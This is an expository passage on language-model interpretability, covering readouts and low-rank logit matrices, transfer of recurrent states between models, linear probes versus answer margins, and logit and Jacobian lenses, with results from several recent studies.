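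In the XOR process, r is 50/50 after either first bit. If the next bit is 0, the probability that another 0 follows is 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The best single prediction for both cases is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in each. In another example from Dixon, two market reports each lead a model to give a probability of 0.6 to an optimistic market, 0.3 to a mixed one and 0.1 to a pessimistic one. The same new evidence then changes these to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for one report and to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for the other. The total variation distance between the new readouts is 0.5, so any rule that makes the same prediction for both reports must be off by at least 0.25 for one of them.

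Neither measuring r more precisely nor fitting a more elaborate rule reduces this error. When the differences are small, an approximate rule may be good enough for one step, but its errors can build up over several. If each step adds an error of 0.02 and later steps preserve earlier errors in full, the total could reach 0.20 after ten steps, but if each step halves the earlier errors, the total stays below 0.04.

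Conversely, contexts with the same information can have different readouts. When Dixon gave a model the same evidence in two prompt formats, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the readouts averaged 0.009 but reached 0.134, above the 0.10 limit he had set in advance. Calibrating each format separately reduced the maximum to 0.011. Dixon used Bayes' rule to combine successive pieces of evidence outside the model, so the results don't show whether the model's own later answers would follow from its readout.

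### Measuring several continuations

The proof applies only to contexts with the same readout, so the remedy is to measure more of the model's later behaviour. A researcher can add a fixed text after each context, such as "What is the password? It is", and record the probabilities of the listed tokens at the end of that text. Twenty such texts and a list of 300 tokens give 6,000 numbers per context. Each text should start from a saved copy of the original state, because Martorell and Bianchi found that asking a question changes the state. If the key-value cache is saved, the model has to process only the added tokens.

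Nobody can list every question that might matter, so the method is practical only if a manageable number of continuations can stand in for the others. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, provide evidence that they often can. They study a table called the extended logit matrix. It has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future text f and a token z. The entry is

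L(h; f, z) = log p(z | h, f) − average over all tokens z′ of log p(z′ | h, f)

To fill in the table, they give the model the history followed by the future text and read the next-token logits. For example, the history h might contain the password, the future f might ask for it, and the next token z might be "heron". Singh and colleagues' table records how likely a whole future is, but here the researcher supplies the future, so a question counts as much as any other even if the model would never have produced it.

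If the matrix has low rank, each history's row is close to a weighted sum of other rows, and a limited set of columns determines the rest, as core tests do. The unembedding matrix guarantees low rank only when the future text is empty, because every row then comes from a hidden state of limited size.

Golowich and colleagues tested several open models with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, keeping 50 tokens per future. They broke each matrix into components and ranked them by singular value, which measures a component's size. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 0.5 for most models and 0.536 for a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo. The squared singular values add up to the squared size of the matrix, and the sum of i^(−2α) stays finite only if α is above 0.5. In that case, a fixed number of components can reach any chosen accuracy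 however large the matrix becomes, whereas with a lower α the number has to grow with the matrix. A smaller OLMo model had an α of 0.374 before training, so the low rank must come from training and not just from the architecture.

The fixed number can be enormous when α is this close to 0.5. If the power law held exactly with an exponent of 0.536, the largest 500 components would make up about three-quarters of the squared size of a matrix with 10,000 components. In an infinite matrix they would make up just under 40 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent would take tens of trillions of components. The probabilities may be easier to approximate than the logits, because errors in the logits of improbable tokens barely affect them. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the approximation also fell steadily as the researchers added components, at a similar rate for matrices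 of different sizes.

Golowich and colleagues also computed the matrix with nonsense futures, which they made by shuffling the tokens among all the future texts. Many of the weighted sums that linked histories with real futures also held with the nonsense ones. A standard set of continuations might therefore reveal a good deal about a context, without questions written specifically for that context.

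They used this to generate continuations of 50 target passages from Wikipedia. For each target, they found weights that made a weighted sum of other histories' rows match the target's row. They then gave the model only the other histories, summed the resulting logits using these weights, sampled a token and appended it to every history, repeating this for 15 tokens. They gave the model the target only when finding the weights.

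One comparison directly tests a single-position readout. It uses a second set of weights, fitted only on the next-token logits, with no future text. With these weights, the first token's distribution closely matched the one the model gives after the target itself, but the distributions for later tokens were much further off than with weights fitted on many futures. The full method also did better than an earlier checkpoint of the model and the same model with a shorter context. It still beat both when the other histories and the futures were nonsense, though its divergence from the model was larger.

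These results are averages over futures taken from ordinary text, and an average can hide a difference like the one the password makes. Suppose one future in 10,000 contains a request for the password, and the approximation gives "heron" a probability of 0.5 where the model gives 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for that future is 1 bit, but the average over all futures rises by only 0.0001 bits. A standard set of continuations is suitable for comparing two states in general, but testing for a specific secret still requires asking about it.

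### Comparing transferred states on the same text

Engineers compare states in this way when they move a conversation from one model to another. So that the new model doesn't have to reread the whole conversation, they convert the old model's stored state into a form the new one can use. To test the conversion, they can feed the new model the same continuation twice, once with the converted state and once with the state it computes by reading the conversation itself. They then compare the next-token distributions at each position. If the model wrote its own continuations instead, the two contexts would differ after the first mismatched token, and later differences in the distributions could come from either the state or the new text.

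Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5 models in *Beyond K/V Caches*. These models store three kinds of state. Some layers have a key-value cache. The others have fixed-size recurrent matrices, which change with every token, and a convolution history, which holds features of the last four tokens.

In one experiment, the researchers set the convolution history to zero and fed the damaged and undamaged versions of the model the same 32 tokens. Four new tokens replace everything in the convolution history, but by then the damage had spread to the recurrent matrices. The Kullback–Leibler divergence at the eighth token was 0.070 when they restored only the convolution history after the fourth token, and 0.007 when they restored only the recurrent matrices.

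Restoring both still left traces of the damage in the key-value cache. After this repair, the average divergence peaked at 0.010 at the nineteenth token, and about four-fifths of that came from one of the sixteen cases. A ten-token comparison would have missed the peak.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate conversion leads to more accurate predictions. They transferred states from a model with 4 billion parameters to one with 27 billion and compared three ways of converting the recurrent matrices.

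| Conversion of the recurrent matrices | Reconstruction error | Divergence on the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.007 | 0.648 |
| Corrected using the source's recurrent matrices | 0.284 | 0.691 |
| Corrected using all three kinds of state | 0.247 | 0.678 |

Both corrections brought the matrices much closer to the native ones but made the predictions slightly worse. This result is exploratory because the researchers had used the same 32 documents to choose among versions of the conversion.

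In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) found the same pattern with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, whose recurrent matrices are the same size. A learned conversion had a lower reconstruction error than copying the matrices (0.504 compared with 0.673). But on 64 books, the average loss per token was 2.37 with learned conversions of the matrices and the convolution history, compared with 2.29 when he copied both. The loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token, so lower is better. Villani warns that this comparison also changed how he handled the convolution history, and that the books differed from the texts he used to fit the conversion. In a second experiment, he varied each part separately on 32 web documents from the same collection as the fitting texts. Converting the recurrent matrices instead of copying them raised the loss by 0.028, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.010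 to 0.048.

One likely reason is that the reconstruction error, like cosine similarity, weights all directions equally, while the model's output depends on some more than others. The parts of a state may also have to be consistent with each other, since an exact copy of one part can be slightly worse than an approximate one if the other parts are still approximate. When Cai and colleagues replaced only the converted convolution history with the native one, the divergence rose from 0.593 to 0.618. Replacing only the recurrent matrices reduced it to 0.101, and replacing both the matrices and the key-value cache reduced it to 0.017.

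A shared continuation also makes different states look more alike than they are, because the added text makes many tokens easy to predict. When Villani gave the larger model the stored state from the wrong document, its most probable token still matched that of the native state at 57.8 per cent of positions, so that figure is the baseline for judging his conversions. His best conversion of the right document's state matched at 86.4 per cent of positions, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.022, compared with 0.192 for the wrong document.

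Even at that rate, differences would soon appear in freely written text. If the matches were independent, the top tokens would agree at all of eight positions only about 31 per cent of the time. Villani did not test free writing. Cai and colleagues tested their final system on mathematics word problems. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 96.4 per cent of them when it read the whole prompt itself and 88.3 per cent when it took over a converted state. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than that on its own, solving 89.4 per cent.

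## What can a model represent without showing it in its answer?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent, and its answers alone would suggest that it couldn't tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. But a probe on the model's hidden states classified them with 89.8 per cent accuracy.

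An output readout can miss information that a model represents at several points. The information may never reach the last layer, as with the belief states in the small transformer that Shai and colleagues trained. It may reach the final hidden state but lie along a direction that the fixed set of tokens doesn't measure. Or it may reach the logits without changing which token is most likely.

### Training and testing a probe

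To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples and stores the hidden state h at one layer and one position for each of them. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then fits a vector v, with one weight for each dimension of h, and a constant b, so that

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + b)))

comes out near 1 for the valid examples and near 0 for the others. This is ordinary logistic regression with the hidden state as its input. The vector v is a direction in the hidden-state space, and b sets the threshold along it.

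A probe's success on its training examples means very little, because with 4,096 weights it can perfectly separate 1,000 examples under almost any labels, including random ones. The test examples therefore have to be new and should differ from the training examples in more than wording. Villuri and colleagues built their conclusions from 30 logical structures, each filled in with 20 topics. They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, because picking the best of many layers on the test examples would have inflated the score.

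A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses three controls to check for this. A probe on the untrained network's hidden states shows what is decodable before training, a probe on the prompt's tokens shows what is decodable from the wording alone, and a probe on random numbers shows whether the classifier can fit noise.

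For the logic problems, the probe may detect that an invalid conclusion sounds odd rather than that it is invalid. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its performance did not require logic. Better evidence comes from invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones but swapped who did what. On these, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

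In another test, the models wrote their own conclusions, and the probes were used to predict which were correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a probe on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.818. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, reached 0.947, because most of the model's failures were fragments. Without this comparison, a researcher might have mistaken the probe's result for evidence of knowledge that didn't show in the text.

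### An answer that depends on one number

If the model may answer only YES or NO, its greedy answer depends only on the log-odds of the two tokens. This number, called the margin, measures h along a single direction:

m = (w_YES − w_NO)·h

The answer is YES if m is positive and NO if it is negative. A researcher can calculate m without access to the hidden state.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. But it was positive for all of them, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.4, the model answers YES to both.

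When a model's answers are uninformative, the margin and the probe together distinguish three cases:

| | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated threshold | High | High | A different threshold |
| Verdict missed by the margin's direction | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden state |
| No verdict to find | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing that reads the same hidden states |

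Most of the failure on the logic problems came from a miscalibrated threshold. Villuri and colleagues fitted only a new threshold for the margin, using 29 structures, and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 per cent. Setting the threshold at the median margin did equally well, but this relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid, which nobody would know in ordinary use.

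Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4 per cent and seems to have worked in much the same way. The average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, while the conclusions stayed in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.79) and the AUROC barely rose. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2 per cent, more than a new threshold could achieve, so the reasoning probably added some real computation.

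The threshold depends on the wording. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUROC changed much less. A threshold fitted to one phrasing helped less when applied to another, and accuracy was only 63 to 75 per cent when the two phrasings' offsets differed by about two standard deviations.

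**Verdict missed by the margin's direction.** Villuri and colleagues found no pure example of this, only a modest gap between margin and probe that shrank in larger models:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is allowed (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
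| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

(The largest model's written answers were worse because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.)

The repair here would be to use the probe's verdict instead of the model's. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe was right on 52 (63.4 per cent) of the 82 conclusions that the model got wrong. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0 per cent against the model's 93.2, which implies that it got about 30 conclusions wrong that the model got right.

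A readout can fail to find an answer because the model has not worked one out. To test such a case, the researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B whether an ant moving on a grid ended at a given position. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other paths, so a position alone could not reveal whether it was correct. The model again answered YES to every question. On paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so neither a new threshold nor access to the hidden states would have helped much. On paths of two or three moves, it was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer.

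Both versions of the prompt included the moves, so both contained the information needed for the right answer. A linear probe tests only whether the network has already combined the moves into a verdict that a weighted sum of its activations can pick out. A more complicated probe might find a verdict where a linear one doesn't, but it might also do some of the navigation itself.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others have called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, which fits their logic problems better than it fits other results in this area. The models in Laubrock's study often ranked human and AI texts the wrong way round, which no choice of threshold can correct. For the smallest model in the prompt-injection study by Dong and colleagues, the gap between the probe and the best output score was about three times as large as any gap on the logic problems.

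Villuri and colleagues also found a reversal. When they told the 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. Swapping the two answers would turn that into 0.97, but a researcher would need labelled examples to know to swap them.

### Decoding hidden states with another checkpoint's matrix

The margin depends on both the hidden state and the unembedding matrix, and training changes both. If a model starts to choose the right verb halfway through training, either its hidden states have begun to encode whether the subject is plural, or they already encoded it and the unembedding rows for the verbs have begun to use it.

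Suppose a model's hidden state has two numbers, and the second is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. After one plural subject, the hidden state is h = (0.2, 1). If the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (−0.5, 0), the margin is −0.1 and the model outputs "is". If further training changes that difference to (−0.5, 1), the same hidden state gives a margin of 0.9 and the model outputs "are".

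He and colleagues tested this with a readout swap, multiplying the final hidden states from one checkpoint of a Pythia model by the unembedding matrix from another. They compared the result with the model's own choices and with a probe. After 512 training steps, Pythia-6.9B did no better than chance at choosing between "is" and "are" after prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". Swapping in the best matrix from any other intermediate checkpoint also gave chance-level results. But the probe could already tell singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly.

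This looks like a verdict that the margin's direction doesn't show. But a model that gave "is" the higher probability after every prompt would also be right half the time, as Qwen was with YES, so the accuracy alone doesn't rule out a miscalibrated threshold.

Swapping in a later matrix helped more with predicting ordinary text. The matrix from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 by 1.50 nats and on those from step 512 by 0.15 nats. The hidden states therefore held information about the next token that the model's matrix at the time did not decode.

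Swapping matrices can easily mislead. The final matrix raised accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 0.800 to 0.925 for hidden states from step 1,000. But training can rotate the whole coordinate system, so He and colleagues also rotated the final matrix to match the one from step 1,000 as closely as possible. Accuracy then dropped to 0.566. Rotation doesn't change how the rows are arranged relative to one another, so a better arrangement alone can't explain the gain. On ordinary text, though, matrices from other checkpoints still did better than the model's own after alignment.

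To test whether the unembedding matrix causes the delay, they trained three models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast that matrix learned. The faster it learned, the sooner the models' outputs caught up with the probes, while the final losses differed by no more than 0.06. They ran each version only once. The delay occurs mainly early in training. In Pythia, the matrix reorganised most between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, so the delay is a problem for people who date when a model learned something, but much less so for people who study finished models.

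### Grammar and sentence probability

Some properties, such as grammaticality, have no answer token. A language model gives every sentence a probability, but a grammatical sentence can be improbable because it uses rare words or describes something strange, and a sentence with a common grammatical mistake can be quite probable.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate signal of grammaticality. They copied 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged the copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to tell the originals from the damaged copies, and tested it on sentences from standard grammar benchmarks.

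On BLiMP, a large collection of such sentences, the probes had AUROCs between about 0.71 and 0.79 across six models, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for the average log-probability per token. The probes did worse than probability at distinguishing plausible from implausible grammatical sentences, such as an actor winning an award or a battle. Their scores also correlated only weakly with probability on BLiMP (0.23 to 0.31). The probes were evidently detecting something closer to grammar than to likelihood.

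Probability does better when the two sentences are nearly identical, because rare words and strange content then affect both probabilities about equally. It identified the right sentence in 75 to 80 per cent of BLiMP's pairs, compared with 80 to 88 per cent for the probes. On Dutch pairs it beat the English-trained probes in all four models, although the probes usually did better in other languages when the sentences weren't paired. Part of the probes' advantage therefore comes from the difficulty of comparing the probabilities of unrelated sentences.

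As with any probe, this accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the signal when it writes. To find out, a researcher has to change the signal and check whether the output changes.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer hidden states across the texts.

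The differences were related to the training even though the texts were not. To turn a difference into words, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens came out. The top tokens included "Culinary" for the cake model, and "cat" and "kitty" for a model that had learned to favour cats by training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers added the cake model's difference to its hidden states and asked for a joke about a barista, the model produced a baking method.

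They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. Using up to five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that saw only ordinary replies did so for 39 per cent, with up to 50 questions. The second agent didn't see output probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how much they would have revealed on the same web texts.

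For the intervention, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden states that lay along the difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The models were therefore using the difference, and at least two were using it on ordinary text, where it made their predictions worse, as one would expect from overfitting.

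The traces depend on how narrow the training is. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. Training models for general chat left little or no trace. Milano and Marocco's depression training was narrow, so comparing hidden states on unrelated text might well have revealed a trace of it. But even if the difference decoded to "sad", it would be unclear, as it was with their word probabilities, whether the model had acquired a disposition or a tone of voice.

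### Turning hidden states into lists of tokens

A probe finds only the property that the researcher has labelled, but a lens needs no labels because it turns a hidden state from the middle of the network into a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens does this by skipping the remaining layers and applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to the hidden state. This works reasonably well in late layers, but in early layers the lists are often meaningless because the network uses different directions for the same content.

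*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which corrects for those changes of direction. If someone nudges the hidden state at layer ℓ slightly, the final-layer hidden states at that position and later ones change in response. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix J_ℓ for each layer, and then computed

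lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the same formula without J_ℓ. The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single text mixes a hidden state's general tendency to produce a word with effects specific to that text. Each token has a row in the product W J_ℓ, called its lens vector, and the token ranks high when the hidden state points along that vector.

In one test, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top token in several middle layers was "orange". In the last few layers, it was the rest of the word being copied. The output distribution at that position would have shown nothing about fruit. Even with the corrected lens, readouts from roughly the first third of the network were mostly noise.

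### Testing whether the model uses what the lens finds

When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers measured how much of the hidden state lay along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts at every position, and left the rest of the state unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

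They repeated this on 50 questions that each had an unstated middle step, using a randomly chosen replacement for that step. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the exchange would change the answer directly. The researchers compared exchanging the middle step with exchanging the answer itself at different depths. Exchanging the middle step took effect about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier, which suggests that the model then computed the number of legs from the middle step.

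They also built a vector for each middle step without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each vector into the closest match they could make from 25 lens vectors and the remainder. The lens part held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from affecting the lens part. A probe could probably have read the concept from either part, and its accuracy would not have shown which part the answer depended on.

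Sometimes the model didn't use a concept that the lens could read. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. They then replaced that concept with "French". When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The concept therefore affected the output in some tasks but not in others, and the token list didn't show which tasks were which. This part of the study used only eight passages.

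When the model continued a text with lines of equal length, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65, but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

### What single tokens leave out

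A lens based on the vocabulary can only list tokens, so it handles longer expressions as poorly as a diagnostic vocabulary does. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is the event horizon, and the unstated middle step is a black hole. The Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could also be the start of "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" has the same sum.

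The Concept Lens method takes high-ranking tokens as possible first words and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original prompt in context. To get a vector for each candidate phrase, it prompts the model to keep the phrase in mind while reading an unrelated sentence about Paris, and records the hidden states during that sentence. It then ranks the candidates, together with ordinary tokens, by how closely they match the hidden state under study.

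With the Jacobian lens, the right phrase reached the top ten in at least one of the middle layers 36.6 per cent of the time, on average, across 2,400 questions and five models. A variant of the lens designed for early layers raised this to 54.5 per cent. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, the figure was between 80.2 and 98.8 per cent, depending on the model and the lens. The main difficulty is therefore getting the right phrase among the candidates, which is also the difficulty with choosing a word list by hand.

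Swapping one phrase's vector for another's brought the matching answer into the top ten in 27.6 to 60.9 per cent of trials, compared with less than 5 per cent for random vectors. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both prompts in one pair, although the statements in one prompt contradicted each other. The top phrase was "contradiction between the statements" for that prompt and "youngest person" for the other. Gong and colleagues say the model had detected the contradiction. If so, the detection did not visibly affect the answer, and this may be another case of a concept that can be read out but is not used.

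The top tokens on a lens list are also not the best set for describing the whole hidden state. There are more tokens than dimensions, so many lens vectors overlap, and near-synonyms rank high together. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "sad", (0.95, 0.31, 0) for "unhappy" and (0, 0, 1) for "tired", and the hidden state is (3, 0, 2). The scores are 3, 2.85 and 2, so the top two tokens are "sad" and "unhappy". Both vectors have zero as their third number, so the best combination of them captures only 9/13 (69 per cent) of the hidden state's squared length. Three times "sad" plus twice "tired" reproduces the hidden state exactly.

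To list everything active in a hidden state, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* searches for a small set of tokens, usually no more than 25, whose lens vectors add up to the closest match to that state. This list has less repetition than the top of the ranking, but the combinations never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the hidden states at any layer.
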